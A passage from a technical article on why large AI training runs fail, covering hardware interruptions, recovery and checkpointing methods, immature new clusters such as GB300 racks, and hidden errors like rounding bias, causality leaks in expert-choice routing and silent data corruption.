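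A one-month job on the same cluster had 125 incidents, more than twice as many per day. The job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which needed more custom software, and a larger share of its incidents came from changing or undoing code.

ByteRobust checks the hardware every few seconds. It can detect a lost GPU within 10 seconds, while a conventional system would wait for a timeout. If it's obvious which machine is at fault, ByteRobust removes it and restarts the job. Otherwise it runs tests, tries a plain restart, and then goes back to an earlier version of the code. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines that failed a live check fixed 33% of failures, and a plain restart fixed another 23%.

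When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what every training program is doing at that moment. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same line of code, so the ones stuck elsewhere are suspects. ByteRobust then removes the suspects' entire group of machines without working out which are broken. On the 9,600-GPU cluster, that typically meant removing eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. In one case it removed six machines, and the job resumed on replacements long before engineers established, after several days of testing, that two of the six had defective cores.

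This leaves six healthy machines, or 0.5% of the cluster, unused for a while, whereas a frozen job idles the whole cluster.

### Spare machines and cheaper checkpoints

ByteDance keeps a few machines on standby, with the training software already installed, to replace any that fail. It estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. In a test with 1,024 machines, it needed four spares. Scheduling the replacements was up to 11 times as fast as handing back all the machines and restarting the job. Meta also keeps spare GPUs to avoid a five-minute search for a new set.

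A run can also save checkpoints with little or no pause in training. In an asynchronous checkpoint, the chips copy their state into the server's ordinary memory and go back to training while other software writes the copy to storage. The run can therefore save more often and repeat less work after a failure.

The copying still uses memory and bandwidth, which training may need at the same time. In one measurement by Zhao and colleagues, asynchronous checkpointing made each step seven times as long. Their system avoids this by sending data only when the training network is idle, and by saving only state that no other chip holds. Together with faster detection and reconnection, this cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29 seconds in a test on 128 GPUs.

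ByteDance's version also uses gaps in the network traffic. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, it saved a checkpoint after every step and slowed training by less than 1%. Ordinary checkpoints at that frequency would have cut training speed by more than half. Each machine keeps a second copy of its saved state on a machine in a different group, so the system can remove a whole group without losing that state.

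Checkpointing at every step reduces the first two terms of the loss formula almost to zero. That leaves the restart time, which was the largest term on 100,000 chips to begin with. Spare machines shorten the restart, but Meta's ten-minute figure is already based on having them in place.

### Letting the healthy chips continue

The remaining option is to restart only part of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 data-parallel replicas of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart, and the other 11 keep training with a slightly smaller batch.

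While the other replicas work on the next step, the repaired replica catches up by copying the state they had at the end of the previous one. It contributes a gradient of zero to the current step and applies the same update as the others, so all 12 copies are identical again.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises goodput from 44% to 80%. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, the cluster runs at full strength for 8 minutes, with 11 replicas for 7, and stalls for 3:

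$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

The three-minute figure for the stall is slightly low, because in the single full-scale test the cluster stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it came back. Half of the first stall came from a bug and from software that smooths out sudden changes in power use. Meta had found a remedy for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stalls, goodput would be about 72%.

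The main drawback is memory use, since every replica has to store the full training state. More replicas would reduce the loss from each failure but use more memory, and Meta settled on 10 to 20. The varying batch size could also affect the model. In tests on 256 GPUs, Meta removed up to three replicas at a time and found more fluctuation during training but no clear difference in the final result. Meta had no such comparison at full size.

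Meta's replicas still wait for one another at every step. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) loosens the synchronisation further by letting the replicas diverge and merging them during training.

The system splits the cluster into "learners", each with its own copy of the model and its own data. A central program, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps a shared version of the parameters in 24 fragments. At each step, it collects the learners' current values for one fragment, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and uses the average change to update the shared version. It then sends the updated fragment to the learners, which replace their own values with it. The learners keep training throughout this process.

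A merge can go ahead with a single learner, although the program waits briefly for others if there is time. If one learner fails, the rest continue without it, and it later copies its state from a healthy one. Google simulated the effect on goodput:

| Simulated chips | One synchronised group that restarts in full | One group that continues without failed chips | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
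| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a system with eight learners has the goodput of a single group one-eighth its size. The table is less useful for predicting what a real cluster would achieve. Google assumed one failure per chip per year, about six times Llama 3's rate, so the simulated 150,000 chips fail as often as 870,000 of Llama 3's would. But it also assumed the system can reorganise itself in tens of seconds, far faster than Meta's ten-minute restart. The physical experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips.

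The decoupled learners no longer compute exactly what a synchronised run would, so the model could come out worse. To test this, Google trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Without failures, the synchronised model averaged 70.1 on text benchmarks and the decoupled one 69.8. With simulated failures for 1.2 million chips, the synchronised model averaged 69.7 and the decoupled one 69.8. Results on images were similarly close.

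After post-training, the differences were larger, but neither model was consistently better. Without failures, the decoupled model scored 18.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, against 21.4 for the synchronised one. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it scored 35.4 against 23.8. Google concludes that the method does no harm. Both differences may be noise, as the paper gives only one score per model.

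Synchronisation that is too loose can harm the model. In a test that mixed faster and slower chips, Google let the central program merge with whichever learner was ready, without waiting for the others. Goodput rose from 84% to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait brought the score back to 37.0 without lowering goodput.

The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Google found that the method did relatively better as models grew, which is encouraging for full-size runs, where it would save the most time. But differences of a few tenths of a point on benchmarks could reflect a loss of several percent in effective compute, which a company would have to subtract from the gain in goodput.

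## Why new clusters and new chips fail more often

Chips usually fail most often when the cluster around them is new. The largest training runs often face this higher failure rate, because companies build their largest clusters for them. Lockwood, who supported one such run at Microsoft, recalls that the GPUs were in effect the first off the production line. The processors, network cards, communication protocols and chip packaging were new too. Rare errors that testing had missed appeared once training began at scale. Their messages were often ones nobody had seen before, so automatic recovery could not handle them and specialists had to debug the run while it was in progress.

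Lockwood now argues against building such clusters, but that is little reason to doubt a first-hand account of the work. The account includes no failure counts, so it can't show how much more often new hardware fails.

### What can be wrong with a new cluster

Many early problems are mundane. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue, describes setting up 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 servers. About 10% of the servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and missing network cards. Around a quarter needed their internal cables reseated. A design mistake had split the cluster into eight unconnected networks. Gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front, and almost every port reported overheating before it had carried any data.

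Components also contain firmware, built-in software that controls them, and a bug in it can affect every copy of the part. Salpekar and colleagues report that a fatal firmware bug caused a growing number of drive failures during Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs.

Training software also takes time to support new chips. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that when Upstage trained its model Solar Open on NVIDIA's B200 chips in 2025, runs crashed because a compiler did not yet support the current version of NVIDIA's software. Switching to another manufacturer's chips takes more work. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models from NVIDIA's chips to AMD's MI350X. After optimisation, the models trained up to 1.5 times as fast as they had when simply ported.

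### Early-life failure

Some parts are weak when they leave the factory and fail soon after they go into use. Suppose that 20 of a cluster's 1,000 servers each break down once every 10 days, and the other 980 each break down once every 1,000 days. The cluster has about three failures a day, two of them from the 20 weak servers. Once engineers repair or remove those servers, the failure rate drops by about two thirds.

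Imbue saw this pattern. As a rule of thumb, it expects 3% of machines with the newest hardware to break every week, but a small number break repeatedly until somebody repairs them properly. The company therefore built up a "golden" set of machines that it knew to be reliable.

The Solar Open cluster had 63 servers with eight GPUs each, and training used 60 of them at a time. Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, three servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out. These exclusions reflect operators' suspicions more than breakdowns, because operators often left out a server they thought was slow. The fault records are better evidence of weak machines. Of the ten GPU faults that the operators could trace to a server and a time, three hit the same server, which was not among the three most often left out. If faults struck servers at random, the chance of some server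 having three of the ten would be about 3%.

A mistake in the design, firmware or driver is present in every server until the manufacturer fixes it, so replacing weak parts does not help. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) follows a cluster of up to 2,144 "early-life" AI accelerators of an unnamed type from March to August 2025. At first, the cluster averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. Jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for a median of 2.7 hours before failing. Llama 3's pretraining averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions on about ten times as many chips.

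Many of the cluster's jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. The researchers concluded that some servers were already faulty before the jobs started. Other failures had no documented error code and appeared only as vague messages or silent hangs, which alarms designed for mature hardware often missed.

The cluster improved over four months. The longest uninterrupted large job lasted 24 hours in March and 80 hours in July, although May was worse than April. Average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes, and the share of hardware failures that the system handled without human help rose from 43% to 98%.

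*SIGMA* also reports that effective utilisation of the cluster rose 7.9-fold, but this overstates the technical progress. In March, jobs occupied only about 13% of the available time, apparently because most of the cluster was unallocated. Within the allocated time, the productive share rose from 90% to 99.9%.

### Faults that small tests miss

A test on a few servers will miss most rare faults. If a fault strikes each server once every 1,000 days, a one-day test on four servers has a 0.4% chance of finding it. A run on 2,000 servers would hit it about twice a day.

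Some faults are impossible to find on a few servers, however long the test lasts. Solar Open's training started without major problems in tests on two to four servers. On 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, which wasted nearly 4,000 GPU-hours each time. Each server read data at an ordinary speed, but the training software's large, orderly reads reached the storage system as small, scattered ones. The combined requests from all 60 overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files.

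Staff from several companies had to work together to find the cause, because it couldn't be identified from the training logs or the storage measurements alone. They gave each training process its own files and changed how the storage system deleted files and read data ahead of time, after which loading took less than eight minutes. Training also slowed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU, when the developers went from 16 to 60 servers, and they had to change how they split the model across the chips.

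Network faults can also depend on load. Many of Imbue's ports failed only when they were busy, so the company wrote a program that sent as much data as possible through every port at once. Traffic exceeded 97% of theoretical capacity on most ports, and some switches crashed. Imbue kept the ports that still worked and disabled or repaired the rest.

Other faults take time to appear. In its release notes for GB300 racks, NVIDIA (2026) describes a bug that could freeze the GPU driver after about 67 days of continuous operation. NVIDIA's notes for a related system trace the bug to a counter in the firmware that manages links between GPUs. Even a month-long test would not trigger it. Racks started on the same day could also freeze at around the same time. Formulas that assume independent failures would badly underestimate that risk.

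### Beam's 103 interruptions

The cluster was available to Reflection's run for 20.2 days, so Beam's 103 interruptions came every 4.7 hours on average. The table compares this rate with those of other clusters, assuming eight chips per server.

| Cluster | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures on 6,144 chips at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 pretraining, 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 8.2 hours |
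| Imbue's rule of thumb for new hardware | 4.3 | 7.3 hours |
| Solar Open, 504 B200s | 4.9 | 6.4 hours |
| Beam pretraining, 6,144 GB300s | 6.6 | 4.7 hours |
| *SIGMA* at first, about 1,600 accelerators | 28 | 1.1 hours |

The companies count failures differently, so the smaller gaps may mean little. Beam's rate is also about the same as the average on the worse of Meta's two research clusters, which used older A100 chips. So the comparison is only weak evidence that new NVIDIA chips stop a run more often. The improvement on Microsoft's cluster is stronger evidence, because the hardware stayed the same.

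Beam typically completed its first new training step 9.7 minutes after an interruption. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and finding replacement servers took 5.5 minutes, and restarting the training program took 4.2. Training then regained speed slowly, taking a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection estimates that the whole process takes about an hour.

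Much of that hour still went to training, but the average interruption wasted more time than the typical one. Beam's goodput was 77.0%, so it lost about 121 of the 526 hours in its 21.9-day run. Other uses of the cluster took 41 of those hours, which leaves 80 hours for 103 interruptions, or 47 minutes each. A median restart plus the repeated steps accounts for about 16 of those minutes, and a few long outages probably caused much of the rest. Training also ran slowly after restarts, which wasted roughly another half hour per interruption, judging by the drop in average MFU from 21% to 18%.

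In 19 of 103 cases, the run crashed again before it had regained full speed. Random failures could explain this, even if the repairs were good. Beam trained for about four hours between interruptions, so the chance of a new one within 50 minutes was about 19%, which would give 19 or 20 such crashes. On Microsoft's cluster, by contrast, early crashes were a clear sign of faulty servers.

The causes ranged well beyond the GPUs:

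- Several power failures made the entire fleet unusable. Single servers also went down without warning, and Reflection attributed most of these cases to power faults too.
- Failed network cards left the job frozen. A bug in NCCL stopped it from reporting the fault, so the run waited until another program shut it down.
- The digital credentials that the job used to access other services expired during the run and crashed it.
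- The shared storage system became slow or unreachable several times, twice because of changes elsewhere in the network.
- Switches that connect GPUs within a rack failed, as did some GPU memory.

The NCCL bug shows how adopting a new chip early can force a company to use less-tested software. The bug affected version 2.27, and NVIDIA's release notes list 2.27.5 as the first version that supported the GB300, so Reflection could not avoid the bug by staying with an older, better-tested release. Reflection used a workaround until version 2.28 fixed the problem.

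Reflection relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with fixes that included better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint interval and more robust detection of hardware faults. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

The fixes may not account for all of this gain. If the 1.7 days of other use fell before the relaunch and counted as lost time, goodput without them would have been about 81%. The share of lost time would then have fallen from 19% to 8%, which is still a large improvement for changes that needed no new hardware. However, the period after the relaunch lasted only 3.4 days, so a single power failure could have changed the result noticeably.

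Reflection found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own training software, so it concentrated on losing less compute to each interruption. It gives no figures, but it had used several clusters with different generations of hardware. Meta's two research clusters also had very different failure rates. But expired credentials are a software problem that a company can prevent on any cluster.

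### What acceptance tests can catch

Before a server joined Reflection's cluster, or returned to it after a repair, it had to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that put its GPUs, processor and network connections under heavy load. Reflection also tested whole racks. It classed a server as a "repeat offender" if it failed the same health check twice.

Testing all 6,144 of Beam's GPUs for 2.5 hours would use about 15,000 GPU-hours. By the estimates above, an average interruption wasted about 8,000 GPU-hours, so the test would save compute overall if it prevented two. Evidence from Microsoft's cluster also supports testing. Its scheduler began assigning jobs only to servers that had passed a check, and the researchers credit this with longer uninterrupted runs, although they made other changes in the same months.

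Longer tests find more faults. Imbue checked network bandwidth for about 15 minutes to find unstable links, but its test of communication between servers could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a random stall. Imbue usually saved the longer test for new machines or ones it suspected were faulty.

Reflection graded the 18 servers in each rack and used the best 16 for pretraining. The other two ran less important work and served as spares. This kept 11% of the GPUs out of the run but let a rack continue when a server failed. The Solar Open cluster had three spare servers, but operators often used them to replace suspect machines, which at times left too few servers to restart the job.

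New hardware also has to calculate correctly. When Reflection moved training to a new cluster, it compared the loss at each step with the loss on the old cluster and tested whether the differences averaged zero. Engineers had to generate the model's initial parameters on CPUs, because different generations of GPU can produce different random numbers from the same seed.

### NVIDIA's rack-sized systems

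NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks use NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, to link 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost like one large server. Previously, NVLink connected eight GPUs in a typical server. The larger group speeds up communication, but a single fault can affect more chips.

As of August 2025, no company had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* by Patel and Nishball (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They reported that the copper backplane that carries the NVLink connections was still unreliable after long burn-in tests, and that operators complained of poor tools for diagnosing it. Patel and Nishball called for stricter acceptance tests before manufacturers handed racks to customers.

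NVIDIA has been fixing these systems steadily, with six software and firmware releases for GB200 racks between June 2025 and March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The March 2026 release for GB300 racks stabilised connections between GPUs and network cards, and corrected a switch setting that could shut down healthy NVLink ports after brief congestion. Reflection's NVLink faults carried the same general error code, but they may have had a different cause.

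Some problems affect the whole rack. Customers have to upgrade all the servers and switches in a GB300 rack together, so they cannot safely try new firmware on one server first. In rare cases, a power failure can corrupt the database of the program that manages the NVLink network beyond recovery. On GB200 racks, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that a failed attempt to reset a GPU may require restarting the entire rack.

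An update can also introduce new faults. The March 2026 release for GB300 racks came with a warning that processor cores might freeze more often. Systems with memory from two major manufacturers would not start without an extra patch.

Release notes describe possible faults without giving their frequency. By late 2026, Beam had shown that a company could complete weeks of pretraining and reinforcement learning on thousands of GB300s. Patel and Nishball's report is therefore out of date on what these racks can do, but it is still useful as a record of how long they took to become fit for large runs. They were still unfit more than two months after NVIDIA's first full software release for the GB200.

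### Whether to wait

A company could let a cluster mature before it starts a large run. Let $W$ be the number of days the run would take with perfect goodput, $q_0$ the goodput today and $q_1$ the goodput after waiting. The run takes $W/q_0$ days if it starts now and $W/q_1$ if it starts later, so waiting gives an earlier finish only if the wait is shorter than

$$W\left(\frac{1}{q_0} - \frac{1}{q_1}\right)$$

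For Beam, $W$ was about 17 days. With goodputs of 73.2% and 92.3%, Reflection would have gained from waiting only if the cluster could have matured in less than five days. Waiting makes more sense on a much larger cluster. On 100,000 GPUs with a goodput of 44%, a run with a $W$ of 60 days would finish sooner if a delay of up to 47 days raised goodput to 67%. Both results overstate the value of waiting, because a run that starts now can also benefit from fixes made along the way, as Beam did.

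Waiting is also expensive. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a 72-GPU GB200 rack at about $3.9 million for a large buyer. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $5.4 billion, or about $90 million a month spread over five years. A delay also gives competitors time to release a better model first.

Software for a new chip usually gets faster, but the speedup is a weak reason to delay a training run. Patel and Nishball found that software improvements alone raised training speed by 57% during 2024 on a benchmark with 128 H100s. At that rate, waiting three months would shorten a 60-day run by only about six days.

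Many faults appear only under load, so leaving a new cluster idle does not make it more reliable. It is better to fill the cluster with smaller jobs first. A job on $n$ chips fails at a rate proportional to $n$, and each failure stops all $n$ chips, so the lost chip time grows with $n^2$. Ten jobs that each use a tenth of the cluster therefore lose, in total, a tenth as much chip time as one job that uses all of it. Companies have plenty of smaller jobs to run, because most of their research compute goes to experiments. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 servers while it was still repairing its network, which helped it find the reliable parts.

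Small jobs would not have exposed Solar Open's storage problem, so a company also needs short test runs on the full cluster, with the real software, data and checkpoints, before it starts a run lasting months.

Another option is to do the large run on older chips and use the new ones for experiments. Patel and Nishball calculate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so the GB200 has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth it. If the new cluster has a goodput of 75% and the old one 95%, the GB200 has to be about twice as fast.

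This option becomes less attractive as each new generation widens the gap in speed, and each generation has little time to mature before the next arrives. CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* says the cloud company finished setting up and validating the first rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation in June 2026, a year after the first full software release for the GB200. According to CoreWeave, NVIDIA usually redesigns one or two chips per generation but redesigned all of them for Vera Rubin.

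## Hidden errors that corrupt training without stopping it

The faults described so far stop or slow a run, so engineers usually learn about them within minutes or days. With a hidden error, the chips keep running at full speed and the loss keeps falling, but the finished model is weaker than it should be for the compute it used.

Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* in May 2026 after talking to an unnamed person about why pretraining runs fail. The main causes that came up were adding a bias to the calculations and breaking causality, which lets a model use later words to predict earlier ones.

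### Why a small bias can do more harm than a large random error

Every update in training contains some error, because chips round their results and each batch is only a sample of the data. Suppose each of $T$ updates moves a parameter by slightly the wrong amount, with a constant error $b$ and an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$. The total error is then about

$$bT \pm \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

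Constant errors accumulate faster than random ones, which partly cancel. Over Beam's 473,000 steps, a constant error would grow 473,000-fold and a random error 688-fold. A constant error 1/688 the size of the random error in each step would therefore be just as large by the end.

This overstates the damage, because later updates partly correct earlier ones. For a single parameter $x$ with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $h$ is a positive constant, the best value is $x = 0$ and the true gradient is $hx$. If a bug adds a constant $b$ to the gradient, the updates stop at $x = -b/h$. The loss there is $b^2/2h$ above its minimum, and further training doesn't reduce it. Random errors only make $x$ jitter around zero, and engineers can shrink the jitter by making the updates smaller towards the end of a run.

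The loss curve looks normal in either case, because a slightly wrong gradient still points mostly downhill. The loss falls, but not as far as it should.

### Sums that stop growing

Rounding can bias a sum when a chip adds many small numbers to a large one. FP16, a 16-bit number format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers from there to 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, which is halfway between two numbers FP16 can store. The standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048.

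A program that starts at zero and adds 1 to a running sum 10,000 times therefore gets stuck:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Final sum | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 2,048 | about 5 times too small |
| BF16 | 8 | 256 | about 39 times too small |
| FP32 | 24 | 10,000 | none |

Patel's notes use the same example but say that the FP16 sum stalls at 1,024, which would make it ten times too small. That is wrong for standard FP16, which can store 1,025 exactly.

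Real gradients have different sizes and signs, so their sum rarely gets stuck so completely. But a small contribution is still rounded away if the running total is a few thousand times larger. If many of the lost contributions have the same sign, the error biases the sum.

The order of addition matters too. Adding the 10,000 ones in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 10,000 even in FP16, because the numbers in each addition are similar in size. Another remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. This replaces the bias with random error, which is less harmful.

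The simplest remedy is to use FP32 where precision matters. Reflection used BF16 for most of Beam's weights and activations but kept a master copy of the parameters in FP32. Without that copy, many updates would have had no effect, because adding less than about 0.004 to a BF16 parameter with a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. Reflection also used FP32 to combine the experts' outputs and to calculate the scores used to assign tokens to experts.

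According to Patel's notes, an error of this kind held up the original training of GPT-4. OpenAI was apparently using FP16 to add up numbers across its chips, so small gradients disappeared when added to large sums. The story is second-hand, and Patel calls it a rumour in the companion flashcards, *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*. FP16 can lose small gradients in this way, but that doesn't establish that it happened to GPT-4.

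### How later words can leak into earlier predictions

A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it. But during training, the chips process a whole stretch of text at once, so the software must stop information flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. If some gets through, the model can partly copy the next token instead of predicting it, which lowers the loss.

In a mixture of experts, the leak can come from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. The usual method, token-choice routing, sends each token to the experts with the highest scores for it. This can overload some experts and leave others idle. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens, starting with those that have the highest scores. This makes the load even, but whether an expert takes a token depends on the scores of other tokens, including later ones.

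Suppose an expert takes two tokens out of four, and the third word is either "river" or "road":

| Position | Score in "The long river ends" | Score in "The long road ends" |
|---|---|---|
| 1: The | 0.6, taken | 0.6, taken |
| 2: long | 0.5, taken | 0.5, not taken |
| 3: river or road | 0.3, not taken | 0.9, taken |
| 4: ends | 0.2, not taken | 0.2, not taken |

At position 2, the model has to predict the third word, which is "river" if the expert processes "long" and "road" if it doesn't. Later layers can detect whether the expert processed "long", and training strengthens their use of this signal because it lowers the loss.

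When the finished model writes text, the third word doesn't exist yet, so it cannot push "long" out of the expert, and the model loses a clue it has learned to depend on. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes the same mismatch between training and use.

How much information can leak this way? Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked it out from the number of ways in which the experts can choose their tokens. With $N$ experts, $T$ tokens and an average of $K$ experts per token, each layer can carry

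$$\frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{KT/N} > K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{K}{N}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and two per token, that is more than 5.6 bits per layer, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The formula gives the capacity of the leak, though, and a model may learn to use only a little of it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a real model would use the leak. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the pool of tokens each expert chose from. When they cut the pool to 512 tokens, the loss was about 10% lower than with larger pools. They then shuffled tokens between pools before the experts chose, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its neighbours. The improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the leak.

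A company could easily mistake such a drop for a breakthrough. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new routing method lowered the loss of a 2.4-billion-parameter model by 2.5%, as much as training on 1.6 times as many tokens would have. The false improvement at DeepSeek was about four times as large.

Sun and colleagues also measured what happens when the future tokens are no longer there. They trained a smaller model with expert-choice routing, then tested it with a rule that looks at each token separately:

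| Pool during training | Training loss | Loss in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| 64,000 tokens | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| 512,000 tokens | 2.840 | 2.843 |

Ordinary token-choice routing scored 2.893 in the test, so the smallest pool looked better than token choice during training but was worse in use. The leak accounts for only part of the gap, because selection from a small pool is also noisier. With pools of 8,000 tokens or more, expert choice beat token choice even in the test.

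These results suggest that the danger from the leakage depends on the size of the pool, although Wang and colleagues call the leakage fatal. In a large pool, a single later token hardly affects whether an earlier one gets its place. But the largest model that either study trained with expert-choice routing had only 2.4 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn to use weaker clues.

Token dropping can cause the same problem. Some systems let tokens choose their experts but limit how many tokens each expert can process. If an expert drops the tokens with the lowest scores, a later token can displace an earlier one, just as "road" displaced "long". Dropping tokens in order of arrival avoids this, but it drops more tokens from the end of the text. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that many late tokens were dropped when the model processed instructions, which differed from its main training data.

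DeepSeek's own method balances the load without a leak. It adds a small correction to each expert's score. The correction is lowered if the expert was overloaded in the previous batch and raised if it was underused. Because the correction depends only on earlier batches, it can't leak information about the current text.

In notes, Patel repeats a rumour that expert-choice routing was why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, and says that token dropping was apparently a problem for Google's Gemini 2 Pro. The notes contain no evidence for either claim. A serious leak from expert-choice routing should show up as soon as a company lets an early checkpoint write text. For the Llama 4 rumour to be true, Meta would have had to skip this test, misread it or find the problem too late.

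### SmolLM3's restart and the torch.sum bug

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company found and fixed a hidden error. In 2025 the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 H100s. The logs looked normal for two days. But after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on benchmarks than its smaller predecessor, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, had done at the same point. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

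The engineers had tested nearly every other change from SmolLM2, so they suspected tensor parallelism, which splits each layer between GPUs. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. They trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's setup, once with the split and once without. The loss was consistently higher with the split.

Both GPUs had used the same random seed to generate the model's initial parameters, so the two halves of each split layer started out correlated instead of independent. The engineers found the fix, adding each GPU's number to its seed, within a day of noticing the poor scores.

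Hugging Face had to restart the run from the first step. It expected that the faulty run, if continued, would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 with almost twice the compute, which would make the bug's compute multiplier a little under 0.6. The restart wasted about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the planned run. The same share of GPT-4.5's estimated cost would be about $35 million.

The bug went unnoticed in earlier experiments because their 3-billion-parameter models also used tensor parallelism. Both sides of each comparison had the same fault, so the results looked sensible. The bug may also have influenced the design of the final model. Two newer optimisers became unstable in tests at that size, and Hugging Face chose an older one. It suspects that the seeds caused the instability but hasn't confirmed this.

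OpenAI found a different kind of bug while training GPT-4.5. It was in torch.sum, a function for adding numbers in the widely used software library PyTorch. Staff discussed the training run in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded conversation from April 2025. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* reports that the bug appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, it caused silent errors that took a lot of work to trace.

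OpenAI ran most calculations with its own specialised code and used PyTorch's functions only in unusual cases. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, described a fault that caused a crash once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss. It would have been even easier to miss in a small test. If every chip is equally likely to trigger the fault, one that occurs once per 1,000 steps on the full cluster would occur only once per 100,000 steps on a hundredth of the chips.

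### Chips that calculate wrongly

A chip can also return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the unplanned interruptions in Llama 3's pretraining to it. Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). These figures can include only the cases that companies found or could estimate.

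Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each server with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Their software made every calculation exactly repeatable, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the faulty hardware.

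On the worst server, 2.9% of the results in one part of the model were wrong, while other servers produced fewer than one wrong result in a billion, or none. The errors came in bursts, and individual results could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the overall error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

During pretraining, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the parameters gradually drifted apart. The drift did little harm in most follow-up tests. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, the models from most faulty servers were about as accurate as those from healthy ones. Their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently.

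One server was a clear exception: its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on a reading task, and the model's accuracy was zero instead of 91%. Two other servers had spikes earlier in the same task, but their models recovered.

These tests ran each model entirely on one faulty server. A large run averages that server's gradient with many others, so a 5% error from one of 100 groups of chips would change the average by only about 0.05%. But averaging does not protect against a value that is extremely large or not a valid number.

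The size of a loss spike poorly predicts the lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits during 1% of training steps in two models with about 130 million parameters. Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Faults in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to barely changed the loss when they occurred, but led to the worst final losses.

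Errors in the backward pass depended more on the size of the gradient. Computers store a number's scale in a group of bits called the exponent. Changing one of these bits from 0 to 1 can multiply the number by 65,536, and the reverse change divides it by the same amount. Small gradients have more zeros in the exponent bits with the largest effect, so a fault is more likely to make them much larger. Xia and colleagues reduced the damage by scaling the gradients up during the calculation.

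The injected faults were artificial and the models were tiny, so the results are better evidence of where to look for errors than of how much a large run would lose to them.

### How engineers find hidden errors

A reference implementation is a simple, slow version of a calculation, which engineers trust. Reflection wrote one for each important operation in Beam and compared every faster version with it. The tests covered both the forward and the backward pass, used the same shapes as the real model, and included extreme values. Reflection blocked any software update that changed the expected results.

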